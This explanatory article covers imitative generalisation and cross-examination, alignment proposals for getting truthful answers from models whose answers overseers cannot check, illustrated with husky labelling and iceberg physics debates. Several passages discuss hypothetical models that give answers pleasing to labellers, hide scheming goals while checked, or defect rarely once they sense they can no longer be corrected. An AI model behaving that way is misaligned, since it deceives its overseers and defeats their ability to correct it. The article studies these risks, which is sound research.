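# Imitative generalisation and cross-examination as ways to learn what a model knows

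## What a model knows and its overseers cannot check

Imitative generalisation and cross-examination are proposed methods for getting truthful answers from a model when its overseers cannot check the answers. They belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In imitative generalisation, developers search for a readable hypothesis that people find plausible and that helps them predict known data. People then use the hypothesis to answer questions without known answers. Cross-examination adds a rule to debates between AI models: a debater may question separate copies of its opponent about what a statement meant. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed imitative generalisation in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes cross-examination as part of their debate research at OpenAI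 in the second half of 2019.

Both methods address what researchers call the problem of scalable oversight. Developers shape a model by giving it feedback on its work, and the quality of that feedback depends on how well they can judge the work. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gave the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot steer the model towards a better one.

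In this literature, a model knows a fact if it uses that fact, in whatever internal form, to do its task well. Suppose a trading model buys a company's shares because its calculations point to a merger. The model's owners can learn very little from the purchase alone, so they would like to ask the model what is going on at the company and hear about the merger.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, started with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can test its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. To predict her well, the model may develop a detailed representation of her thoughts, since they explain her words. But nobody can observe Alice's thoughts to check the model's answers about them, and the training does not reward the model for putting its representation into words.

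Christiano counted a fact as accessible if people can check it directly, with the help of other accessible facts, or if it comes by transfer, meaning that the simplest model that supplies some accessible fact also supplies this one correctly. For instance, a model that learns to predict the next minute, hour and day might also predict the next month, though Christiano was unsure how far one could rely on that. All other facts are inaccessible. The figure on a bank statement is accessible, but how much money the account holder really has may not be. The state of the alliances behind senators' votes may also be inaccessible, even though how they will vote is accessible.

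*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem with an imaginary society that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its engineers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' motion many days ahead. They can check every prediction by observing the planets. But if the network has learned something like a law of motion, that law is encoded in a mass of numbers that no one there can interpret.

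Christiano argued that the accessible facts are not enough, because people care about what is actually happening as well as what appears to be happening, and because those who can act only on what they can measure will lose to those who can also use the other facts. He compared people limited to measurable facts to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured quantities. The company would use up whatever it did not measure, such as its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

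### Two policies with the same score

An obvious remedy is to train the model on questions that people can answer reliably, then ask it the questions they cannot. In a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano described two policies (ways of turning questions into answers) that this training could produce. Under the intended policy, the model translates its picture of the world into words and reports it honestly. Under the instrumental policy, it gives whatever answer will score well, which in the simplest case is the answer a human labeller would write.

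On a thousand training questions with correct human answers, both policies get every answer right, so the score can't be used to choose between them. They differ only on questions that the labellers could not have answered. If the model's predictions include someone blackmailing Alice tomorrow, but a person looking at the same evidence would notice nothing, the intended policy answers "yes" when asked whether anyone is blackmailing her and the instrumental policy answers "no". Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes this failure as a model giving only "human-like" answers even where it knows that a different answer is best. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from later work on eliciting latent knowledge, illustrate it with the question of whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. When the observations look the same either way, a "human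 simulator" answers "yes" even if the diamond is gone, while a "direct translator" answers "no" in that case.

The score may even favour the wrong policy. If the labellers got ten of the thousand questions wrong, an honest model loses ten points, while a perfect imitator of the labellers loses none. Collecting more data of the same quality widens the gap.

A training process that prefers simpler models also tends to favour the instrumental policy, which predicts the labeller. A model that works among people already needs some way to predict them, and the instrumental policy can reuse it. The intended policy needs extra machinery to translate the model's internal representations into natural language. Christiano once illustrated this with invented figures. In his example, both policies share a picture of the world that takes a trillion bits to specify. Specifying the translation into honest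 language might take another 10,000 bits, while the instruction to predict the labeller might take only 1,000.

Changing the scoring rule does not obviously help. Developers could reward answers to uncheckable questions for being plausible and consistent with one another, but a capable model can also compute which answers will pass those checks. Honesty does have the advantage of needing less computation, since the instrumental policy works out what is true and then what to say, whereas an honest model could stop after the first step. Christiano saw no easy way to exploit this, because a training process that simply picked the model that used the least computation would give up much of what makes the models capable.

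These arguments establish a risk that training scores cannot rule out, but they do not establish how often it comes true. Christiano's impression from seven years of conversations was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected to find a way to get sufficiently smart models to generalise honestly, while many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano called for experiments on whether honesty on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones. He then knew of nobody who planned to run them.

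### Priors, likelihoods and shifted data

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, something other than the data has to decide between them. In Bayesian statistics, this is the *prior*, which is how probable a hypothesis is before one sees the data. The *likelihood* is how probable the data are if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after one sees the data is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

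*Model 16*, part of an online modelling tutorial, uses the example of a headache that could be caused by dehydration, indigestion or a brain tumour. To illustrate the rule with invented figures, suppose that on a given day one person in ten is dehydrated, one in ten has indigestion and one in 10,000 has a brain tumour, and that a headache follows in half the cases of dehydration, a twentieth of the cases of indigestion and half the cases of tumour. Multiplying how common each condition is by how often it causes a headache gives 0.05, 0.005 and 0.00005. Given a headache, dehydration is therefore ten times as probable as indigestion, which seldom causes headaches, and a thousand times as probable as a tumour, which often causes them but is very rare.

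Suppose a clinic trains a neural network on its summer records to predict which patients will report a headache. In those records, the patients who had drunk too little water were exactly those who came in on hot days. Two rules therefore fit the records equally well: people get headaches when they drink too little, and people get headaches when it is hot. Their likelihoods are equal, so only a prior can separate them. A doctor would bet on the first rule. The network has no medical training and may learn the second because temperature is easier to pick up from the records.

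If the clinic tests the network on summer records held back from training, either rule will pass. Those records are *independent and identically distributed* (IID) with the training data, which means that each is a separate random draw from the same source. In winter the clinic's questions come from a different source, a change called *distribution shift*, and the two rules give different answers for a thirsty patient on a cold day. Barnes writes D for the data with known answers and D′ for the questions people want answered, and the problem arises when D′ does not resemble D.

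Neural networks are most reliable on IID data, but even there a good test result bounds only the average error. A model that gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of giving none on a 1,000-question test.

### The neural network's own prior

Every learning method favours some hypotheses over others before it sees any data. This inductive bias can be treated as the method's prior. Rohin Shah, summarising Christiano's 2020 post *Better priors as a safety problem* in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that a neural network's prior is significantly worse than a person's because it does not encode things like causal reasoning or logic. One result is that networks need more data than people do, which is a problem of capability. Christiano claimed that the poor prior is also a safety problem.

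His argument begins with a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable way of predicting. If P is universal and Q is any other computable prior, there is a positive constant c such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every possible body of data x. If c is one millionth, for example, P always gives the data more than a millionth of the probability that Q gives them. This fixed handicap stops mattering once there is enough data. With limited data it matters a good deal, and a hypothesis that avoids it has an advantage.

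To show how a hypothesis could get round a prior, Christiano imagined one that favours short programs, but in a clumsy language where every character must be written ten times. The shortest program that explains the data may well start with a small interpreter for a better language and continue in that language, so the learning method now contains a second, better prior inside its own. Christiano feared that the best inner priors come with a program that reasons and pursues goals, and that predicts well because good predictions serve those goals. Such a program might predict perfectly for as long as people can check it, then do something quite different. Its goals might also concern only accessible facts, which would put systems that try to serve people's less measurable interests at a disadvantage.

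Christiano considered these problems huge obstructions in theory but thought it unclear how serious they would be in practice. The step from universal priors to real neural networks relies on their similarity, and he offered no experiment to support it. However, the case for a better prior does not depend on scheming programs, since the clinic's network contains none and still fails in winter.

His preferred remedy was to give the system a good enough prior from the start, so that no program inside it could gain by using its own. Imitative generalisation is his attempt to do this, using people's sense of what is plausible as the prior. Shah saw two benefits: people could read what the system had learned, and training would reward it for generalising as people do. But he thought a system with the right incentives might still pursue power and give human-approved answers only as a means to it.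 A fix for that problem might also fix the unsafe prior, in which case developers could skip the difficult work of building a human-like one.

### Amplification and plain debate

Imitative generalisation and cross-examination both build on earlier proposals for helping people judge more than they could alone. One is amplification, which Christiano devised. Barnes explained it on the podcast AXRP in 2021 using the question of where to go on holiday. A person could split the question into smaller ones about climate, the price of flights and the state of her passport, and give each to a copy of herself, who could split it further in the same way. This produces a tree of tasks, each small enough for one person to do. Since nobody has such copies, developers train a model to imitate a person doing the small tasks. They then let a person use that model on larger tasks, train a new model to imitate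 the two working together, and repeat. A person with this kind of help is called an *amplified human*.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving came up with, explores a similar tree but follows only one path down it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic rules. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only some of the possible arguments, but if each debater has chosen its strongest line, the way this exchange ends is evidence about all the exchanges that did not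 take place. Developers use the verdicts to train the models, and afterwards a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated it as an empirical question and gave some early evidence. They showed that, in theory, if an algorithm limited to a modest (polynomial) amount of computation replaced the human judge, perfect debaters could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. In a small experiment, debaters revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Neither result involves a person weighing arguments in ordinary language, where a clever debater has more room to mislead.

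Barnes told Filan that debate extracts one kind of knowledge very inefficiently, if at all. Sometimes a model's only ground for a claim is that a rule of thumb worked on all its training data and seems reasonable in itself. To check that within a debate, the judge would have to go through the training data again each time such a rule came up. Christiano had reached a similar view in 2020, when he doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment at scale on their own, because both would eventually run into inaccessible knowledge. Imitative generalisation was his response to this problem. Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing its story during the argument, and it uses a method that isn't available in human debates. Barnes told Filan that developers can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the exchange, which has no knowledge of what came later.

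## Labelling huskies with imitative generalisation

Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains the method using the task of labelling photographs of dogs by breed. The human labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of photographs, D, labelled with the correct breeds, and want to label another set, D′. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some huskies in D′ are standing on grass.

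As with the clinic's summer records, two rules fit D equally well: a picture shows a husky if it contains a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or if it has many white pixels in its lower half. A neural network trained on D may learn the second rule, which detects snow, and miss the huskies on grass. The labellers would guess better, because even someone who has never seen a husky expects the name of a breed to refer to the animal and not to the ground under it.

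*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) introduces the method through cases where people can do most of the work themselves. If D and D′ are both small, someone can study all of D and then label all of D′, without any machine learning. If only D′ is large, people can study D, label a random sample of D′, and train a model on those labels to label the rest. For cases where D is also too large for anyone to study, Christiano proposed giving people a text, z, that contains the lessons of D in a few pages. In the husky example, z is a guide to labelling pictures of dogs, and the method is a way of finding the best guide.

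Barnes acknowledged that in real life an employer would give the labellers a book on dog breeds or let them look through D and take notes. The method is meant for tasks where no such book exists and the link between the features and the labels is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### Two judgements about every guide

People judge each candidate guide in two ways. For the human prior, they read the guide without looking at the data and judge how plausible it is. For the human likelihood, they assume that the guide is true, look at pictures from D one at a time, and judge how probable a given answer is for each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every question is "Is this a husky?" and that the answer is yes or no.

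With unlimited time, people could do this for every guide and every picture, which is the idealised version that Barnes described on AXRP (2021). But a thousand candidate guides and a hundred pictures would already require 100,000 likelihood judgements, so developers collect a sample of each kind of judgement and train models to imitate them. One model predicts how plausible people would find a guide. Another predicts how probable people would find an answer, given a guide and a picture.

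Few people could estimate the probability that a whole guide is true. Barnes suggested showing them two guides, or two answers, and asking which is more plausible, then fitting the model to their choices. Christiano thought that people might also find it easier to estimate how many times more plausible one guide is than another. Such a ratio is enough, because the search only has to rank the guides. A simple preference shows which guide is more plausible but gives little idea of how much more, and the size of the difference matters.

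Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, asked what would stop the imitating model from learning about the data itself, so that z no longer mattered. Christiano replied that the model only predicts what a person would answer given z. Suppose z is the rule about snow and the picture shows a husky on grass. A person who takes z as true will answer "probably not a husky", and the model is scored as correct for predicting that answer, even though the answer is wrong. Knowledge about huskies can improve the fit to D only if it is written into z, where people can read it.

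### Searching for the best guide

The search looks for the guide with the highest total score:

z* = the z that maximises log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), summed over every pair (x, y) in D.

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and P(y | x, z) is the human likelihood. This is Bayes's rule in logarithms, which turn a product of probabilities into a sum. The sum treats the pictures as independent given z. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, and a guide that leads by one nat is about 2.7 times as probable as its rival.

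Some invented figures show how the search separates the two rules. Let D contain 100 pictures of dogs, in which every husky is on snow and no other dog is. People who use the dog guide ("a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf") give the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on each picture, and so do people who use the snow guide ("a husky is a picture with snow in it"). The logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.051, so each guide scores about −5.1 nats over the 100 pictures, and the data do not favour either one.

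The prior can distinguish the two guides. Suppose that people give the dog guide a log prior of −10, which is a probability of about one in 22,000. This is low because any specific guide is one of a great many. They give the snow guide −25, or about one in 72 billion, because snow doesn't determine a dog's breed. With the log likelihoods added, the totals are −15.1 for the dog guide and −30.1 for the snow guide. The dog guide's total is 15 nats higher, which makes it about three million times as probable.

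The same sum gives a low total to a guide that states no rule and only lists the 100 answers. People using the list would get every picture in D right, so its likelihood score could be as high as 0. But to someone who has not seen the data, any list of 100 yes-or-no answers is as plausible as any other, and there are 2 to the power of 100 of them. The list's log prior is therefore about −69.3, far below the dog guide's total. A larger D does not help the list, since each further answer lowers its total by 0.69 nats and the dog guide's by only 0.05.

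Finding good guides is much harder than scoring them. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which means they calculate which small change to each number in the network would improve the score, then make those changes. Text can't be adjusted this way, because there is no small step from "fluffy" to "wolf-like". Barnes and Christiano both suggested that people could write and revise guides while a model learned to imitate the way they explore, and the model would then take over most of the search. Christiano said that to compete with ordinary training, the search has to be nearly as easy as fitting a network directly to D, and he thought it looked harder. Barnes told AXRP that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work in practice, only versions that would do roughly the right thing given unlimited resources.

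The imitating models also need new human judgements as the search proceeds. Suppose that developers trained them on guides about coats, ears and snow, but the search has moved on to guides about how dogs walk. The models are now rating guides unlike any in their training, which is the kind of shift the method is meant to avoid. A search for high scores also tends to find guides that the models overrate. People therefore keep judging guides close to the current best one, and developers retrain the models on those judgements. The models need to be accurate only near the current z, which reduces the work.

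### When the data outweigh the prior

In this example, the dog guide won because both guides fitted D equally well. That assumption is generous because anyone can see snow, but how to recognise a breed is probably much harder to explain in words than to teach with examples, as Barnes noted. Barnes also noted that people who look for features named in a text may do worse than people who rely on unconscious pattern recognition.

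Suppose people using the dog guide give the correct answer a probability of only 0.80 on each picture. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, so each picture now lowers the dog guide's score by 0.172 nats more than the snow guide's. The dog guide starts 15 nats ahead and has lost 14.95 nats of that lead after 87 pictures. From the 88th picture onwards, the snow guide has the higher score.

| Guide | Log prior | Probability per picture | Log-likelihood over 100 pictures | Total |
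|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog guide, easy to apply | −10 | 0.95 | −5.1 | −15.1 |
| Dog guide, hard to apply | −10 | 0.80 | −22.3 | −32.3 |
| Snow guide | −25 | 0.95 | −5.1 | −30.1 |

*Bayesian Concept Learning*, a set of teaching notes, gives the general rule that "data overwhelms the prior". The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples while the log prior stays fixed, so with enough data the best hypothesis is the one that fits best. Statisticians usually find this reassuring, because people who start with different priors end up agreeing. Here it is a problem, because D contains no husky on grass and more pictures of the same kind only increase the snow guide's lead. With 1,000 pictures the lead would be about 157 nats, and no plausible human prior could make up for that.

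Mistakes in the labels can have the same effect. In the case where both guides score 0.95, suppose that D includes some beagles on snow mislabelled as huskies. People using the dog guide give each wrong label a probability of 0.05, while people using the snow guide give it 0.95. Each mistake lowers the dog guide's log-likelihood by about 2.9 nats relative to the snow guide's, so six are enough to reverse the result. A single correctly labelled husky on grass would set the snow guide back by the same amount. A few well-chosen examples can therefore help more in choosing between the guides than hundreds of ordinary ones.

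The search can also consider other guides. A better one might read: "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. In D, every husky also happens to stand on snow." If the labellers know which set a picture comes from, they can use the snow to label D and ignore it when they label D′. Suppose they score 0.95 per picture with this guide and give it a log prior of −18, since the coincidence makes it less plausible. Its total is −23.1, which beats both the snow guide and the hard-to-apply dog guide. So the result depends on which guides the search finds and on people's priors. Another way to close the gap is to make the dog guide easier to apply, and Barnes suggested adding a diagram of each breed's key features. A later section covers her more ambitious idea, in which z is a neural network with labelled parts.

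### How good people's priors have to be

In the discussion of Barnes's proposal, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, which he considered the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people are not great at it but replied that nothing better is available. She said amplified humans could adopt a neural network's prior if they came to think it was better than their own. She added that science is mostly collecting data, which bears on the likelihood, but that scientists still need a prior because infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones.

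Her reply shows that the human prior is the best one available, but not that it is good enough. How accurate it has to be depends on the data. When two guides fit D equally well, only the order of their priors matters, so people could overrate the snow guide by a factor of a million (about 14 nats) and the dog guide would still win. When the snow guide fits better, the size of the gap between the priors matters too. If people put the guides 10 nats apart instead of 15, the snow guide takes the lead at the 59th picture instead of the 88th. Ngo's objection is therefore weak for huskies, where people have strong and sensible expectations. It is stronger in a subject like protein folding, where a layperson may have no view on which of two rules is more plausible.

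Ngo also pointed out that z will contain many claims, and that he had no idea how to assign a prior to all of them together, even in theory. *Notes on Learning the Prior* works through this difficulty. The prior of a guide is the probability that every statement in it is true. If a guide contains 1,000 independent statements and people are 99 per cent sure of each, its prior is only about one in 23,000, a log-probability of −10.05 nats. If the statements all mean the same thing, the prior is still 99 per cent. A single statement that is certainly false makes it zero. Real guides lie between these cases, so people have to judge how the statements depend on one another.

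They cannot always do this by looking at a few statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives an example with a four-sided die. Take the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two are true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three, because a roll of 1 makes them all true. Replacing "1 or 4" with "2 or 3" leaves the probability for any two statements at 1/4, but now no roll makes all three true. So someone who checked a guide's statements only in pairs could miss that they can't all be true together.

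Barnes replied to Ngo that people only have to judge whether a particular change makes a guide more or less plausible, rather than work out the prior of the whole guide, and that they can use amplification to help. This is much easier for most edits. Replacing "wolf-like" with "snowy" plainly makes the guide less plausible, whatever the rest of it contains. But an edit can also conflict with a statement hundreds of pages away, and Barnes said she wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice. A later section covers further problems with guides that are too long for anyone to read.

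### When the search is a Bayesian update

People are asked for separate judgements, rather than for what they believe after seeing the data, because nobody can take in all of D. The scheme is an attempt to work out what people would believe if they could, with machines doing the part that takes too long. Whether it can do this exactly depends on what kind of thing z is.

So far, the search has returned a single z, the most probable guide, which statisticians call the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. Barnes told AXRP that she intended z as the best distribution over hypotheses, not as a MAP estimate. Christiano also wanted z to express uncertainty, for example by stating that R0, the average number of people whom one infected person infects, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. *Notes on Learning the Prior* finds some ambiguity here. Its author found it difficult to see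 how the scheme, wherever it has been described concretely, could produce anything other than a MAP estimate.

The difference can matter a good deal when the dog guide is hard to apply and scores 2.2 nats below the snow guide. The snow guide is then about nine times as probable, so a Bayesian who considered only these two would give it 90 per cent and the dog guide 10 per cent. A MAP search keeps only the snow guide. Shown a husky on grass, people with only that guide would put the chance that it is a husky at 0.05. With both guides, weighted as the Bayesian would, they would put it at about 0.13, which is still a poor answer but might lead someone to look again.

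To get the full Bayesian answer, let h stand for a single guide and let z(h) be the weight that z gives to it. The search then has to maximise

Σ z(h) · log P(D | h) − KL(z ‖ prior), summed over every guide h.

The first part is the log-likelihood of the data, averaged over the guides according to their weights. The second part, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far z has moved from the prior. It is the sum of z(h) · log[z(h) / prior(h)], which is zero when z equals the prior and positive otherwise. Using Bayes's rule, one can rewrite the whole expression as

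log P(D) − KL(z ‖ posterior).

Since log P(D) does not depend on z, the best the search can do is reduce the remaining divergence to zero, which happens only when z equals the posterior. In this sense, as Barnes wrote, the scheme gives the same result as a correct Bayesian update on all of D.

The minus sign before the divergence is essential. If z puts all its weight on one guide, its divergence from the prior is minus that guide's log prior, or 10 nats for the dog guide and 25 for the snow guide. Subtracting these gives the earlier totals of −15.1 and −30.1. Adding them would give 4.9 and 19.9, so the search would choose the snow guide because people find it implausible.

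The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas a person who is unsure between two guides averages the probabilities themselves. Suppose that one guide works for adult dogs, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 on adults and 0.1 on puppies, and another guide does the reverse. People start out 90 per cent sure of the adult guide. D contains 50 adults and 50 puppies, so both guides fit it equally well, and a Bayesian would stay at 90 per cent. But a person who holds the guides at 90 and 10 per cent gives the right answer a probability of 0.82 on adults and 0.18 on puppies, while a person who holds them at 50 per cent each gives it 0.5 every time. Over 100 pictures the even split scores 26 nats better, and the penalty for diverging from the prior is only half a nat. A search that used people's reported probabilities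 would therefore move to roughly even weights, although the data favour neither guide.

Christiano expected people's answers to reflect the uncertainty in z. The scheme therefore matches Bayes's rule exactly only in an idealised version. This makes little difference in the main husky example, because the dog guide is three million times as probable as the snow guide, which leaves almost no uncertainty to average over.

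### Taking the guide to the grass

Once the search has produced z*, people use this guide to label a random sample of D′. For example, a labeller sees a photograph of a husky on grass and judges how likely it is that the photograph shows a husky. The guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, so she has no reason to consider the grass. Developers then train a final model to predict the labellers' answers, and that model labels the rest of D′ by itself. A person with the guide can check any answer that someone doubts.

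One reader asked Christiano whether this just postpones the problem, since the final model is another neural network with a strange prior. Christiano replied that developers can draw as many samples from D′ as they like, and that neural networks do fine when the data in use is the same kind as the training data. People have already done the difficult generalisation from snow to grass. Another commenter noted that the network's prior still has some effect, so two networks with different designs, trained on the same answers, will still give different labels to some pictures. Christiano claimed only that generalising from one kind of data to another now depends on human beliefs.

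Ngo proposed what looks like a simpler scheme and asked how imitative generalisation would differ from it. The scheme trains an oracle (a model that answers questions) to make predictions and explain its reasoning, rewarding it for correct predictions and penalising it for explanations that sound fishy. Barnes answered that this doesn't force the explanations to match the oracle's actual reasoning. An oracle could pick out huskies by the snow and write "this is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" for each one. It would get full marks on D for both its predictions and its explanations. On D′ it would still look for snow, which its explanations on D would not have revealed.

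Imitative generalisation closes this gap by having people make the predictions. If z describes a wolf-like dog, people look for a wolf-like dog, on snow or on grass. If z describes something else, such as a small dog with short legs, people who follow it will label D badly and z's score will fall. An explanation that sounds good but does not help people predict the data does not improve the score.

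The answers can only be as good as those a person would give using z*. Christiano pointed out that this is "human-level" in a fairly restrictive sense, since even a person might do better after years of practising on D. The final model also has to be capable enough to imitate people well. Barnes wrote that if it is not, how the system generalises will depend on a mixture of the people's abilities and the model's.

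### Failures too rare to show up in training

Training the final model on samples of D′ still bounds only its average error. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model trained on N human answers and then used on 10N further questions from the same pool. The model cannot distinguish training from use, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It would probably give no catastrophic answers during training, but with N at 10,000 it would have about a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one afterwards.

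Christiano accepted this and agreed that developers need something else for failures so rare that they never appear in training. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, sided with Kokotajlo. He thought that training a model on samples of the data it will encounter in use makes its behaviour correct in the limit of unlimited data, but that with a finite amount, developers can still end up with a deceptive model that defects some percentage of the time.

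Christiano argues that the method does give people a way to recognise a bad answer. Developers commonly defend against rare failures with *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and then train it on those inputs. This works only if they can tell that the model has failed. With z*, a labeller can tell that "not a husky" is the wrong answer for a picture of a husky on grass, which she could not do without a guide, so the developers can add the picture to the training data. Barnes made a similar point when Ngo asked whether the method distinguishes a fragile model from one that pursues the wrong goals. She replied that if people can check any answer, they need only worry about rare or random defection, and not about a model that misleads them on every question they could not otherwise have checked.

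When a commenter asked whether an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered slightly to fool it, Christiano said yes, because the final model imitates its overseers' judgements, as existing image classifiers do, and would fail for the same reasons.

Christiano and *Notes on Learning the Prior* both point out that assuming the data stay the same is an idealisation. Photographs taken next year will differ from this year's D′. If the change is gradual, people can use the same guide to label a fresh sample and retrain the model. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises a harder case, in which a model learns to keep track of time, or to tell when its developers can no longer modify it. Such a model could match the labellers on every sample they draw and change its behaviour only afterwards, and a better guide to huskies would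 not prevent that.

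## The melting iceberg and cross-examination

Imitative generalisation gives people a guide they can apply themselves. The judge of a debate instead has to weigh arguments about a subject she does not understand, when one of the debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules that would help her, and arrived at cross-examination after simpler rules had failed.

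### Physics puzzles and lay judges

In these experiments, two people who understood physics debated in place of highly capable models, and a person who knew little physics acted as judge. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. Barnes and colleagues compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying her according to how good her answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. If they could find rules under which the physicist earned more by being honest, developers might use similar rules to train a model.

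The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same because the ice cube displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. The team wanted questions that smart judges often got wrong and that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily explain why.

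At first the team stayed close to the basic rules of Irving and colleagues, with debaters taking turns to write up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines, which were judges' accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading a single explanation for either the correct or the incorrect answer. But the workers tended to rush. The team then tried better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

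Barnes and colleagues dropped the baselines and set a simpler target: judges should pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team reasoned that honesty needs a clear and systematic advantage, and that a high threshold is quicker to test than a small statistical difference. However, their writeup gives no accuracy figures for free text or the formats that replaced it. They wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but readers have only the team's judgement and some sample debates to go on, so they cannot tell how close the team came to the target.

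### From free text to structured rounds

In a debate, the honest debater is supposed to be able to keep pressing on a flaw in an argument until the dispute is about something small enough for the judge to check. When debates were in free text, the dishonest debater could often evade this. In one debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand the question and asking a new one.

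The judge then had to keep track of which questions were still open, and the debaters often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their arguments. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way and make only true claims within that framework. This put the honest debater in the weaker position of attacking someone else's argument.

Filan asked Barnes whether a judge who read more closely could solve this problem. She thought the problem was more fundamental. When two physicists each claim that the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot tell which claim to look into by reading more closely. But the debaters do know, so the rules should use their knowledge.

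The team therefore divided the debates into rounds, in which both debaters write at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total, and then objects to parts of the other's argument in up to 250 more. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the debate continues until no challenged objections remain or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. Whoever wins the final round wins the whole debate. The judge reads that round, with the earlier ones for context, and decides whether the disputed claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it.

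Because the debaters write simultaneously, neither gains from going first or last, and both have to make a constructive case. The team had not decided how to choose which objection to pursue, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose. Barnes later described a better rule to Filan, in which a debater gives up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover those points by exposing it, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

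### The ambiguity problem

The structured rounds made one dishonest tactic easier to see. Debaters had little room to define their terms in 250 characters, so they could later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient.

Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble in it floats in a tub full to the brim. The dishonest debater argues that once the air escapes, the iceberg will float lower and displace more water, so the tub will overflow. Some invented figures show the error. Let the iceberg contain 1,000 millilitres of ice, weighing 900 grams, and a 200-millilitre air bubble entirely below the waterline. It displaces 900 millilitres of water. Then the ice cracks, the air escapes and water from the tub fills the hollow.

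| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 ml | 900 ml |
| Air in the bubble | 200 ml | 0 ml |
| Ice and air together | 900 ml | 900 ml |

If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but the tub does not overflow because the extra 200 millilitres of ice below the waterline only make up for the lost air. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but its displacement does not increase.

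The dishonest debater uses both readings, taking "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when challenged on the claim that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air when challenged on the claim that the water spills over. In general, the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y. X is true under one reading and implies Y under another, but no reading does both. This is very similar to the *motte-and-bailey fallacy*, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged.

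The honest debater can point out the switch or ask for a definition, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably. To follow the complaint, the judge has to compare two parts of the argument and notice that they use the same phrase differently. She can't just penalise ambiguity, because the honest debater has the same character limit and will also write ambiguous things. Clearing up one phrase may also leave others ambiguous. "Displacement" could include displaced air, for example, and "weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force pressing downwards, which differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg up. The team expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

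### What "between 5 and 10" means

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the remedy with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater says there are eight. The next round narrows the dispute to the primes up to 10. The honest debater counts four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The dishonest debater counts five by adding three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

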